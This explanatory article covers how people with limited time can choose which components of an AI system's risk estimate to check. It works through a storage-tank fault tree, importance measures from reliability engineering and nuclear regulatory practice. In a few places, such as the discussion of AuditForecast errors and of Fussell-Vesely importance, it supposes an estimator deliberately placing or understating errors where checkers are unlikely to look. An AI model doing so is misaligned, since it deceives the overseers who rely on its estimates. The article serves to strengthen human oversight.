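# Choosing which parts of an AI system's risk estimate people should check

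## A risk estimate with more parts than people can check

A risk estimate is a probability of a harmful event, calculated from smaller judgements. To find the chance that a storage tank will release its contents this year, an engineer usually estimates how often the cooling fails, how often the backup fails as well and how often somebody overfills the tank, and then combines the answers by a fixed rule. Every input that a person can examine on its own is a component of the estimate, and most components are probabilities of single events.

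AI systems now write estimates like this, and they write components faster than anyone can verify them. A language model can list a hundred probabilities in a few minutes, but an engineer may need an afternoon with the maintenance records to check one of them. The people who rely on the total therefore have a checking budget, which is the number of checks or hours they can use on one estimate. A check is a person's independent examination of one component, which may confirm its value or correct it. The checking rule is the procedure, fixed or random, that picks the components to check. The estimator is the AI system that supplies the components and the total.

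Very few people may be available to check an estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Nine experts estimated the components of one of those models, and a single expert reviewed all the values that language models had supplied for the effect of AI on the attacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, lists available time and resources among the factors that determine whether oversight works, along with the overseer's skill and how detectable the errors are.

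When people can check only a few components, it matters which ones they choose. An error in one component may barely change the total, while an error of the same proportion in another can change the conclusion from the plant being safe enough to the plant needing to shut down.

### The storage tank

For example, a plant might keep a reactive chemical in a cooled tank. A toxic release would happen within the year if both cooling systems failed, if somebody overfilled the tank and the automatic shut-off failed, or if the tank ruptured.

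| Component | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Main cooling fails | 0.10 |
| B | Backup cooling fails | 0.02 |
| C | Somebody overfills the tank | 0.05 |
| D | Automatic shut-off fails | 0.01 |
| E | Vessel ruptures | 0.0005 |

Engineers draw this structure as a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to show which combinations of events cause the harmful one. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event directly below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does. The tank's tree has an OR gate at the top that joins "A and B", "C and D", and E.

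Those three branches are also the tank's minimal cut sets. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of failures that brings about the harmful event, meaning that every failure in the combination is necessary. If both cooling systems fail and somebody overfills the tank in the same year, the cooling failures alone are enough to cause a release, so A, B and C together are not a minimal cut set.

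The arithmetic takes two steps. Within a cut set the probabilities multiply, provided that the events are independent: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 for the cooling and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the overfilling. Across cut sets they add:

0.002 + 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.003.

Adding the chances is a shortcut that engineers call the rare-event approximation. It double-counts any year in which two cut sets occur together. The exact calculation multiplies the chances that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from one: 1 − 0.998 × 0.9995 × 0.9995 = 0.002998. Vesely and colleagues put the shortcut's error at no more than about 10 percent when the total is below 0.1, and always on the cautious side because the sum is slightly too high. For the tank the error is less than 0.1 percent, so all later totals for the tank are plain sums.

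Independence is a much bigger assumption. If the backup cooling failed whenever the main cooling did, for instance because both ran off one power supply, the probability of both failing would be 0.10 instead of 0.002.

Suppose a release costs 1,000 units, and stopping work for the year costs 5 units and removes the risk. Running the tank at a risk of p then has an expected cost of 1,000 × p, which equals the cost of stopping when p is 0.005. This value of p is the decision threshold, the risk above which the decision maker would act differently. At the estimated risk of 0.003, running the tank has an expected cost of 3 units, less than the 5 for stopping, so the plant runs it.

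An error in one component can change the right decision. If the true probability that the backup cooling fails is 0.06, three times the stated one, the cooling cut set rises to 0.006 and the total to 0.007. The plant should then stop, but the stated estimate leads it to run, at an expected cost of 7 units instead of 5. If instead the shut-off is three times as likely to fail as stated, the total is 0.004 and running is still right. Both components are probabilities that a safety device fails when needed, and a reader can't tell from the two numbers in the table which is more dangerous to get wrong.

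Vesely and colleagues work through a more lopsided case, a pressurised tank that ruptures if its pump runs too long. One relay, with a failure probability of 0.00003, can cause a rupture by itself and accounts for 86 percent of the total probability. A timer relay in the same system is more than three times as likely to fail, at 0.0001, but its failure does harm only if a pressure switch also fails. If the timer relay were ten times as likely to fail, the total would rise by about a quarter of one percent, while the same change to the first relay would make the total almost nine times as large. Someone who checked the largest probabilities first would therefore check the timer relay before the relay that affects the total most.

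### AI forecasts with visible components

Until recently, an AI forecast was mostly a page of prose ending in a number, with few parts that people could check separately. Several systems from 2026 produce forecasts that are easier to check piece by piece. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a set of instructions and output rules for a language model that can search the web and run code. Its test questions are about share prices, sport and music streams rather than accidents, but the same format would work just as well for a risk estimate.

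The model first derives a base probability, from a standard quantitative model where one fits. It then lists factors that the base leaves out, and gives each one its evidence and an odds multiplier. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a base probability p₀ has odds o₀ = p₀ / (1 − p₀). A multiplier, written LR for likelihood ratio, compares the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen with the chance of seeing it if not. Values above 1 push the forecast up. The last step is mechanical:

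o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ, and p = o / (1 + o).

As with the tank, the multiplication is valid only under an independence assumption. Here the pieces of evidence must be independent given the outcome, so the model is instructed to merge factors that share a cause.

One of the published cases asks whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The overnight price was $296.71, and the model put a typical daily movement at 1.53 percent. With no drift in either direction, those figures give a base probability of 0.236. Weak index futures received a multiplier of 0.85. The shares had repeatedly climbed past $300 in the preceding days and mostly slipped back by the close, which received 0.78, and good earnings with a share buyback received 1.12. The unrounded base has odds of 0.308, and so

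0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229, and 0.229 / 1.229 = 0.186.

The shares did not close above $300. Three research agents that argued in prose had put the probability at 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43. One outcome is not enough to tell which forecast was the most sensible, but over 562 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the structured version did better than the same language model reasoning in prose. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.1225, compared with 0.1342 for prose.

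The 0.186 estimate is useful to a checker because its parts can be checked separately. A person with an hour might notice that the overnight price was already below the previous day's close of $297.84. The fall in the futures had probably reached Apple's price by then, in which case the 0.85 factor counts the same bad news twice. The stated reason for the factor is that a base with zero drift contains no signal from the futures. That is true of the drift, but the starting price may already reflect the futures. Without the factor, the result is 0.212. Starting from the previous close would have given a base of about 0.32 and a final figure of about 0.26. That is a larger change than removing any one of the three factors would make, so the starting price is worth checking too.

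Errors in the components are common enough to justify checking them. Cao and colleagues had a language model compare the factors in a set of share-price forecasts with what happened afterwards. It judged 73 percent of the directions correct and 66 percent of the magnitudes well calibrated, and it found overstated factors substantially more often than understated ones. These percentages are rough, because the model had the benefit of hindsight and makes mistakes of its own. The audit also found that some forecasts left out important factors. News of an Iran ceasefire was driving the whole market for forecasts that resolved on 22 April, but only about half of them included it, although it often appeared in the system's own search summary. Nothing suggests that these errors were deliberate, but an estimator trying to get a false total accepted could put its errors in the components it expected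 nobody to check.

Other recent systems divide the work similarly. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show a language model one piece of evidence at a time and ask what it implies about the outcome. A fixed formula then combines the answers with a starting probability. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), language-model agents formulate an engineering problem, and a separate program without a language model runs the resulting code and returns the failure probability. Anyone can reproduce a number calculated this way, but repeating the calculation won't correct a wrong assumption in the formulation. The *ANCHOR* paper (2026) describes a system that combines factors from a language model using Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. It recommends human oversight and routine audits of the factors, because the calculation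 doesn't filter out invented or biased ones.

### Which component deserves the check

Someone who can make only one check on the tank could ask which component moves the total most, which is most uncertain, or which could change the decision. These similar questions can have different answers, and each has its own family of methods.

People can see which components move the total by changing one at a time, holding the rest fixed, and recomputing. Vesely and colleagues suggest a quick version in which an analyst tries a high and a low value for an event and gives it no more attention if the total barely changes. Chen and colleagues remove one piece of evidence at a time and report how far the forecast shifts. Of the three Apple factors, the failure to hold above $300 has the largest effect by this test, and without it the forecast would have been 0.227.

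For the tank, the answer depends on what counts as an equal change. If each probability is increased by 0.001, E has the largest effect, raising the total by 0.001, while B raises it by 0.0001 and A by 0.00002. If each probability is doubled instead, A or B adds 0.002 to the total, and C, D or E adds only 0.0005. Both comparisons are reasonable, which is one reason reliability engineers have several importance measures.

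This arithmetic doesn't show how good the numbers are. A probability of 0.02 for the backup cooling could be based on a thousand test starts or on a paragraph in a manual. Evidence about uncertainty has to come from elsewhere, such as plant records or disagreement between repeated runs of the estimator. The AuditForecast logs contain a hint of such disagreement. On one class of share-price questions, 91.8 percent of the forecasts used the same type of model for the base probability, but they took the volatility figure that the model needs from different sources. A checker might reasonably check the volatility figure before the formula. Sensitivity analysis takes ranges for the components and calculates how much each contributes to the spread of the total.

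Even an influential and uncertain component may not be worth checking, because the decision may be the same for every value it could plausibly take. The tank's total has to rise from 0.003 to 0.005 before stopping becomes cheaper than continuing. If the other components stay the same, A would have to double to 0.20 or B to 0.04, while C, D or E would have to be five times higher. If an engineer cannot tell whether D is 0.005 or 0.02, that fourfold range only moves the total between 0.00275 and 0.0035, and the plant keeps working at either end. Checking D might be worthwhile for some other purpose, but it cannot improve this decision. Value-of-information calculations extend this reasoning to estimate how much each check is worth.

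The costs matter here as much as the probabilities. If stopping for the year cost 50 units instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.05. Even if the main cooling were certain to fail (A = 1), the total would be only 0.021, so no correction to A alone could justify stopping the plant. A would still be just as uncertain as before and affect the total just as much.

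## Importance measures from reliability engineering

A fault tree for a nuclear plant can contain more than a thousand events, too many to study closely. Since the late 1960s, engineers have ranked these events with importance measures, calculated from the tree and its probabilities. They mostly use the rankings to decide which parts of a plant to improve or maintain, but the rankings can also guide checking. Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, points out that modellers can use the measures to decide which parts of a system to model accurately and which to treat in less detail.

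A checker can compute these measures from only the estimate's structure and stated probabilities, and so can rank a hundred components before looking at the evidence for any of them. But those probabilities may be wrong, which affects some measures much more than others.

### Birnbaum importance

Birnbaum importance is how much the total risk changes per unit change in one component's probability. The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in 1969, and Rausand, in *Component Importance*, derives it in three equivalent ways. Let R be the total risk, x the probability of one component's event and I the component's Birnbaum importance. As a partial derivative, with all other probabilities fixed,

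I = ∂R/∂x.

For the tank, R = AB + CD + E, where each letter now stands for the probability of that event. The derivative of R with respect to A is B, so the main cooling has an importance of 0.02. If A rises by 0.01, R rises by 0.0002. The same calculation gives an importance of 0.10 for B, 0.01 for C, 0.05 for D and 1 for E.

A subtraction gives the same numbers. The event either happens, with probability x, or it doesn't. If R₁ is the total risk when the event is certain and R₀ is the total when it is impossible, then

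R = x R₁ + (1 − x) R₀ = R₀ + x (R₁ − R₀).

This is linear in x with slope R₁ − R₀, so I = R₁ − R₀. The tank's total is 0.021 with A set to 1 and 0.001 with A set to 0, so the difference is 0.020, as before. According to Rausand, most fault tree programs calculate Birnbaum importance this way.

Birnbaum importance is also the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the harmful event would happen if the component failed and would not happen if it worked. In an ordinary fault tree, an extra failure can cause a release but never prevent one. With the states of all other components fixed, the component's failure therefore makes a difference of 1 if the component is critical and 0 if it isn't. R₁ − R₀ is the average of these ones and zeros over all states of the other components, so it equals the probability that the component is critical. The main cooling is critical when the backup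 has failed and neither of the other two cut sets has occurred, which has probability 0.02 × 0.9995 × 0.9995 = 0.01998. The small gap between this and 0.02 comes from the rare-event approximation.

The backup cooling fails less often than the main cooling but is five times as important, because it is critical when the main cooling has failed, which happens about one year in ten. The main cooling is critical only when the backup has failed, about one year in fifty. Rausand shows that the more reliable of two components always has the higher Birnbaum importance under an AND gate, while the less reliable one does under an OR gate. The difference under an OR gate is often small. For example, two events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 have importances of 0.99 and 0.90.

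A component's own stated probability, x, has no effect on its Birnbaum importance, R₁ − R₀, because R₁ and R₀ are the totals after 1 and 0 have replaced x. If the estimator had stated 0.0002 for the backup cooling instead of 0.02, the backup's importance would still be 0.10. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, reports this property as the main criticism of the measure. The criticism makes sense for someone choosing which pump to replace, because replacing a pump that almost never fails achieves little. But a checker doubts the stated probability, so it helps that the ranking doesn't rely on it.

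This protection covers only the component's own value. If B were stated as 0.0002, A's importance would drop from 0.02 to 0.0002, and a checker following the ranking would have much less reason to look at the main cooling.

Karanta also describes a structural version of Birnbaum's measure that uses no probabilities. For each component, it counts the combinations of working and failed states of the other components in which that component is critical. For each component of the tank, the other four have 16 possible combinations. E is critical in 9 of them, and A, B, C and D are each critical in 3. False probabilities cannot change these counts, but the counts don't help people choose which of A, B, C and D to check, because the four are tied. Karanta considers measures uninformative if they treat all failure probabilities as equal, and that seems right for any estimate whose probabilities are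 roughly correct.

### Fussell-Vesely importance and the two risk worths

Fussell-Vesely importance, or FV, is the share of the total risk that comes from minimal cut sets containing the component. The cooling cut set contributes 0.002 of the tank's total risk of 0.003, so A and B each have an FV of 0.67. C, D and E each have an FV of 0.0005 / 0.003 = 0.17. Karanta gives the same definition as a conditional probability, so if a release has happened, there is a 67 percent chance that the cooling cut set has failed. The five values sum to more than 1 because the cooling cut set counts in full for both A and B.

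Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the other two measures, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth, for the US nuclear regulator in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which the total rises if the event is certain, R₁ / R. Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the factor by which the total falls if the event is impossible, R / R₀. They recommended RAW for deciding what to keep reliable and RRW for deciding what to improve. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) lists inspection programmes among the activities that the two measures could help prioritise.

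| Component | Stated probability | Birnbaum | FV | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main cooling fails | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| B: backup cooling fails | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 33.7 | 3.0 |
| C: somebody overfills the tank | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| D: automatic shut-off fails | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| E: vessel ruptures | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.17 | 333 | 1.2 |

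The plain sum can't be used to calculate the RAW of E, because setting E = 1 gives a total of 1.0025, and a probability can't exceed 1. Borgonovo traces this kind of error to the rare-event approximation, which is inaccurate once an event is certain. If the vessel has ruptured, a release happens whatever the cooling does, so the total is 1 and the RAW is 1 / 0.003 = 333.

The measures are easy to convert into one another. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write the total as R = ax + b, where ax covers all cut sets that contain the event and b covers the rest. The slope a is the Birnbaum importance, and

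FV = ax / R, RAW = (a + b) / R and RRW = R / b.

FV rises as x rises, so a component that looks unlikely to fail also looks unimportant. If the estimator had put the shut-off's failure probability at 0.001 instead of 0.01, its FV would be 0.02 instead of 0.17, but its Birnbaum importance would still be 0.05.

Since b is the part of the total without the component, b = R (1 − FV), and therefore

RRW = 1 / (1 − FV).

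FV and RRW always rank components in the same order for this reason. To get RAW from FV, note that making the event certain adds a (1 − x) to the total. Dividing by R and replacing a / R with FV / x gives

RAW = 1 + FV (1/x − 1).

For the shut-off this is 1 + 0.1667 × 99 = 17.5, as in the table. Laitonen and Niemelä, of the Finnish nuclear regulator, conclude that any two of RAW, FV and x determine the third. The Birnbaum importance also follows from RAW and RRW, because I = R₁ − R₀ = R (RAW − 1/RRW).

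Sources define these measures differently. Borgonovo uses the reciprocal of RRW, and Rausand notes that some sources subtract 1 from RAW. Weglian's Electric Power Research Institute tutorial, *Cut Set Analysis* (2026), describes Birnbaum importance as the slope of the line but gives the formula as the ratio R₁ / R₀. That ratio is 21 for both the main cooling and the shut-off, although the line is 2.5 times as steep for the shut-off. It's worth checking which formula a program uses before using its ranking.

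### Which measure suits which check

For the tank, FV ranks the two cooling components highest and the other three tied below them. Birnbaum importance and RAW both give the order E, B, D, A, C. The vessel rupture (E) is therefore the first component to check under Birnbaum importance and RAW, but tied for last under FV.

The rankings differ because they correspond to different kinds of error. Borgonovo shows that ranking by Birnbaum importance amounts to ranking by the effect of changing each probability by the same small amount, while ranking by FV amounts to ranking by the effect of changing each by the same small proportion. Adding 0.01 would raise A by a tenth but make E 21 times its stated value. When probabilities differ this much in size, people's and models' errors are usually closer to equal proportions than to equal amounts, so FV is the better guide to ordinary misjudgements.

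FV becomes unreliable when one component's estimate could be wrong by far more than the others. If a component's probability is badly understated, its FV is too small, as with the shut-off at 0.001, and this hides the component from the checker. Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on the component's own probability, so it is more useful when the estimator may have missed the order of magnitude. This difference matters even more when the estimator might understate a component on purpose.

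RAW shows how much the total risk would rise if the estimate had understated an event's probability as much as possible. If somebody had disconnected the automatic shut-off without the estimator knowing, its failure would be certain and the total would be 0.0525, more than ten times the decision threshold of 0.005. RAW usually ranks events in nearly the same order as Birnbaum importance, because R₁ = R + I (1 − x) and the factor (1 − x) is close to 1 unless the event is likely. Weglian observes the same for failure rates below 0.001.

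RRW measures the possible effect of overstating an event's probability by showing how far the total could fall if the event were impossible. This would matter if the estimate had led the plant to stop. The tank's estimate supports running the plant, so correcting an overstated component would not change the decision.

Birnbaum importance also shows how wrong a single component must be for the total to reach the threshold. The total has to rise by 0.002, and dividing this by a component's Birnbaum importance gives the correction needed in that component, which is 0.02 for B, 0.04 for D and 0.002 for E. E needs the smallest correction, but that correction is four times E's stated value of 0.0005.

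In large models the rankings can differ even more. Borgonovo compared them for 20 events from a nuclear plant model. The top event by proportional change was seventh by Birnbaum importance, and the top event by Birnbaum importance was fifteenth by proportional change. The correlation between the rankings was −0.32, on a score that gives extra weight to the top places. Borgonovo had to make up the event probabilities, though, so the result illustrates the problem but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

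### Starting with rough values

When good data are expensive, Rausand suggests that the analyst start with rough estimates, calculate the Birnbaum importance of every component, and then spend most of the time finding good data for the components with the highest importance. Extra work on components with very low importance may be a waste, because they hardly affect the result.

Judging by the tank example, fairly crude numbers are probably enough for this first ranking. Rounding each probability to the nearest power of ten gives 0.1 for A and C, 0.01 for B and D, and 0.001 for E. The Birnbaum importances are then 1 for E, 0.1 for B and D, and 0.01 for A and C. The rounding creates ties but doesn't reverse the order of any two components.

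An analyst who followed the advice literally would still begin with the vessel rupture, because any error in E changes the total by the same amount. But a plausible error in E may be much smaller than one in B. If both could be double their stated values, correcting B would change the total four times as much as correcting E. Rausand says that importance might also depend on how uncertain a component's estimate is, and Birnbaum importance does not measure that uncertainty. The advice works best when the components' plausible errors are broadly similar, or for setting aside the lowest-ranked components.

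Birnbaum importance also depends on how the estimator divides the estimate into components. Suppose the estimator had calculated the probability of overfilling from 50 fills a year and a 0.001 chance of overfilling at each fill. The product is still 0.05 and the total is still 0.003. But the per-fill probability has an importance of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, compared with 0.01 for C, so it ranks second, whereas C ranked last. The number of fills has an importance of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per fill, which cannot be compared with the others because it has different units. Borgonovo warns against such comparisons between frequencies and probabilities. FV avoids the problem because doubling an input is the same relative change in any unit, and both new inputs have the same FV as C, 0.17.

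Sometimes several components are calculated from one number, such as the failure rate for a type of pump. Rausand handles this by differentiating the total with respect to the shared number, which counts its effects on all the components together. If A and B were both proportional to one rate, a 10 percent error in it would multiply the cooling cut set by 1.21 and raise the total from 0.003 to 0.00342. The same error in A alone would raise the total only to 0.0032. A checker who looked only at A and B could miss this, because the shared rate may not be on the list of components.

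### When failures depend on each other

All these calculations assume that components fail independently. Rausand warns that the derivative form of Birnbaum importance isn't usable when components share a cause of failure.

Suppose both cooling systems depend on one power supply that isn't in the original fault tree. It has a 0.001 chance of failing during the year, and A and B cover only the other causes. The usual remedy is to add the shared cause to the tree as a separate event. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, describe how their program, RiskSpectrum, replaces a component's original event with an OR gate that joins the component's own failure and the common-cause failure. With the power supply added, the tank's total becomes 0.004. The power supply has a Birnbaum importance of 1, an FV of 0.25 and a RAW of 250, so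 by two of the three measures it is now among the first things to check.

This change makes the meaning of the importance of "the main cooling" less clear. Setting A to zero removes half of the total risk, while setting the power failure to zero as well removes three-quarters. Bäckström and colleagues say that RiskSpectrum reports the one-half figure and that one could argue for three-quarters. A person deciding whether to inspect the whole cooling system would want the three-quarters figure, because the inspection should also cover the power supply.

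RAW needs another correction. If the main cooling is found to have failed, a power failure is one possible explanation, so its probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. The backup is then also more likely to be unavailable. Setting A to 1 gives a total of 0.022, but also updating the probability of a power failure gives about 0.031. Borgonovo notes that standard software generally just replaces one probability with 1, so the analyst has to make the adjustment.

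### Overlapping and missing cut sets

FV can overstate a component's share even when all the failures are independent. Bäckström and colleagues explain this with an example of three events, any two of which are enough to cause the harm. If all three happen, preventing the first would not have prevented the harm, because the other two form a cut set on their own. FV still counts this case toward the first event's share because the cut sets containing that event have also occurred.

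If each of the three events has a probability of 0.2, the exact total is 0.104. The first event's FV is 0.072 / 0.104 = 0.69. If it were impossible, however, the total would fall to 0.04, so the event is really responsible for 1 − 0.04 / 0.104 = 0.62 of the risk. Bäckström and colleagues recommend this second calculation, which they call fractional contribution:

FC = 1 − R₀ / R.

It also gives the correct answer for a doubling. If the first event's probability rises to 0.4, the total becomes 0.168, an increase of 62 percent. FC and FV are identical under the rare-event approximation, and their exact values for the tank differ by less than 0.001. Weglian says that double counting can become significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. A forecast about human behaviour may have many such components, so FC is the safer default there.

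Another error arises because large fault trees have too many cut sets to list, so programs discard the least likely ones. If a program discarded the tank's cut sets with probabilities below 0.001, a far higher limit than a real program would use, only the cooling cut set would remain. The shut-off would then have a Birnbaum importance of 0 instead of 0.05. So a component's own stated probability can affect its Birnbaum importance after all, because a very low value may remove its cut sets from the calculation. Weglian advises recalculating the whole model with the event's probability set to 1, especially for events with low probabilities.

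### Groups of components

People often check several components together. One visit to the plant might cover both cooling systems, and one set of maintenance records might cover every safety device. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the commission in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that a group of components can be significant even if none of its members is. For the tank, the risk is multiplied by 7 if the main cooling is certain to fail, and by 33.7 if the backup is. If both are certain to fail, a release is certain and the risk is multiplied by 333.

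For most measures, a group's importance cannot be calculated from its members' individual values. Calculating a group's RAW requires a new run of the model with all the group's events set to certain. A group's FV is the sum of its members' FVs only if they have no cut set in common. A and C together have an FV of 0.67 + 0.17 = 0.83, while A and B together still have 0.67 because they belong to the same cut set. Birnbaum importance has no group version because a partial derivative describes a change in one variable at a time.

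In 2001 Borgonovo and Apostolakis proposed the differential importance measure, or DIM, to solve this problem. It starts with a small change dx in every component and divides the effect of one component's change by the effect of all the changes together:

DIMⱼ = Iⱼ dxⱼ / (I₁ dx₁ + I₂ dx₂ + … + Iₙ dxₙ).

The DIMs of all components sum to 1, and a group's DIM is the sum of its members' DIMs. The user has to specify how the probabilities change. If they all change by the same amount, a component's DIM is its Birnbaum importance divided by the sum of all components' Birnbaum importances, which is 1.18 for the tank. If they all change by the same proportion, it is the component's FV divided by the sum of all FVs, which is 1.83 for the tank.

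| Group | DIM, equal amounts | DIM, equal proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling (A and B) | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Overfilling (C and D) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Vessel (E) | 0.85 | 0.09 |

If the errors are proportionally equal, a visit that covers the cooling systems deals with 73 percent of the effect on the total, four times as much as a visit that covers overfilling. DIM makes the assumption about errors visible but doesn't help people choose which assumption to make.

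Its sums are accurate only for small changes. Doubling A or B alone adds 0.002 to the tank's total, but doubling both adds 0.006 because the cut set becomes four times as likely. For large errors in components under the same AND gate, it's safer to change both values and recalculate the total.

### Recalculating after each correction

Correcting one component can change the importance of others. Laitonen and Niemelä demonstrate this with a pump line that fails if its pipe, valve or pump fails. The failure probabilities are 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively, so the pump accounts for nearly all of the risk and the pipe for about 0.1 percent. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel lowers the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe's share of that probability rises to 47 percent, and its RAW rises from 99 to 47,400. The pipe itself is unchanged, and its Birnbaum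 importance is 1 both before and after.

FV and RAW change so much because they are relative to the total risk. If the pipe becomes ten times more reliable, the original pump's share rises from 52 to 91 percent, although the pump's own reliability hasn't changed. Laitonen and Niemelä therefore recommend looking at Birnbaum importance together with the component's failure probability. Their product is the component's absolute contribution to the risk, and neither factor changes just because the total risk does.

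Birnbaum importance can still change when a check corrects another component in the same cut set. If a check of the backup cooling raised B from 0.02 to 0.06, the main cooling's importance would also rise from 0.02 to 0.06, overtaking the shut-off's 0.05. A checker who recalculated would then check the main cooling next, rather than the shut-off, which was next on the original list. If the check lowered B to 0.002, the main cooling would fall to last place, and C, D and E would each account for 42 percent of the remaining risk.

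## How nuclear regulation uses importance measures to direct scrutiny

Most of the practical experience with these rankings comes from nuclear regulation in the United States, where plants have used them since the 1990s to decide how much testing and paperwork each valve, pump or switch needs. Checking whether a stated probability is right is a different problem, but in both cases people have far more items than they can study closely, and they rely on a model that may be wrong.

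Under the traditional rules, equipment counts as safety-related if the plant needs it to withstand any accident on a fixed list, with little explicit regard to how likely each accident is. This equipment must meet special requirements for quality assurance, testing and documentation. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) added a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.69, which lets a plant sort its equipment by importance to safety. Safety-related equipment that ranks low no longer has to meet many of the special requirements, while other equipment that ranks high may have to meet extra ones.

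### How a plant sorts its equipment

The standard procedure is the *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), usually called NEI 00-04, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The NRC accepts it as one way to comply with the rule.

An engineer starts from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a large model of accident sequences and equipment failures, and calculates FV and RAW for each component. The calculation covers two harmful events: damage to the reactor core, and a large early release of radioactive material. A component becomes a candidate for the high-ranked group if it exceeds any of three cut-offs:

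- an FV of 0.005, summed over all the ways in which the component can fail
- a RAW of 2 for any one of those failures
- a RAW of 20 for any common-cause event, in which several similar components fail together.

The third cut-off is higher because a common-cause event disables two or more components at once, so its RAW is naturally larger.

The guide's worked example is a valve with six entries in the model, including failing to open, being shut for maintenance and failing together with similar valves. The largest FV is 0.004, below the 0.005 cut-off, but the six FVs sum to 0.0108. The valve's own RAW is 1.7, but the common-cause failure of this valve and two others has a RAW of 54. The valve is therefore a candidate on two grounds, its summed FV and the common-cause RAW, and the other two valves are also candidates because of the common-cause RAW. If the FVs were not summed, a modeller could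 bring any component under the FV cut-off by splitting it into more entries.

Next, the engineer reruns the model with altered inputs, in case an assumption makes a component look less important than it is. One run raises all the probabilities of human error to the top of their plausible range (the 95th percentile), and another lowers them to the bottom (the 5th). Two more runs do the same for common-cause failures, and a fifth assumes that no equipment is ever out of service for maintenance. In the tank example, if the probability of human error (overfilling) were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the shut-off's FV would rise from 0.17 to 0.38 and its RAW from 17.5 to 38. Lowering an input can also raise a component's importance, because both measures are relative to the total risk. If the probability of overfilling were 0.01, the cooling systems' FV would rise from 0.67 to 0.77.

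Fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown periods are each assessed separately. Their models tend to be more pessimistic than the main one, so a single combined total could hide which components matter in the other models. The engineer then also averages the importance values, weighting each hazard by its share of the core damage frequency. A component with an FV of 0.2 for fire and 0 elsewhere has a combined FV of 0.002 if fire contributes 1 percent of the total. Some plants have only a simpler screening analysis for fire or earthquakes, not a probabilistic model. Because this leaves them without importance values for that hazard, they have to rank all the equipment that keeps its risk low as significant.

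### Defence in depth and the expert panel

Safety-related components that still rank low then go through a check that doesn't use their failure probabilities. The engineer assumes that the component and any identical low-ranked ones in the same system have failed, and looks at what is left to prevent core damage. The more often a type of accident is expected to begin, the more protection must remain, such as extra "trains" (complete sets of equipment that can each do the job).

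| How often the initiating event occurs | Protection that must remain |
|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Three different trains, or two systems with built-in redundancy |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | One train and one redundant system |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | One redundant automatic system |

This test is a useful safeguard against wrong numbers. Somebody overfills the tank about once in 20 years, and without the automatic shut-off nothing remains to prevent a release. The shut-off would therefore fail the test and rank high, even if the estimator had given it a failure probability of one in a billion. An understated frequency of overfilling could still make the test give the wrong result, because the frequency determines which row applies.

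Engineers also test the low-ranked components together. They calculate importance measures by changing one component at a time, but a plant that relaxes its requirements does so for thousands. For this test, they multiply the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked components by a common factor, for example between 3 and 5, and compare the increase in total risk with the NRC's limits. If overfilling and the shut-off had both ranked low, tripling the probability of either one would raise the tank's total to 0.004, below the decision threshold of 0.005, but tripling both would raise it to 0.007. A plant that fails this test may have to lower the FV cut-off, perhaps to 0.0025, and sort the components again.

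The results go to a panel of at least five people, who between them must know plant operations, design, safety analysis, the plant's systems and risk modelling. The panel can raise a low ranking but can't overrule a high one from the main model or the defence-in-depth test. If it thinks the engineers evaluated a component wrongly, it can send the component back for a new evaluation. It has more freedom with components that ranked high only in a rerun, or only for a hazard such as fire that contributes little to the combined result.

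The panel mostly asks about things the model might leave out. For example, its members ask whether a component's failure could start an accident that the modellers dismissed as too rare, and whether the emergency procedures rely on that component alone. So a component ranks low only if the model's results, the defence-in-depth test and the panel's judgement all support that ranking. This means some components get scrutiny they don't need, but reviewers are less likely to miss an important one.

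### Why the procedure uses both FV and RAW

FV picks out components that contribute to the risk now, while RAW picks out components that would contribute a lot if they stopped being reliable. The formula that links the two measures shows how the cut-offs fit together. If x is the component's failure probability, a RAW above 2 means that

1 + FV (1/x − 1) > 2, and therefore FV > x / (1 − x).

For a reliable component, x / (1 − x) is almost the same as x. The RAW cut-off therefore acts as a second cut-off on FV, one that falls as the component becomes more reliable. The two cut-offs are equal when x is about 0.005. A component that fails one time in 20 needs an FV of 0.053 to exceed the RAW cut-off, so it reaches the FV cut-off of 0.005 first. A component that fails one time in 10,000 exceeds the RAW cut-off with an FV of only 0.0001.

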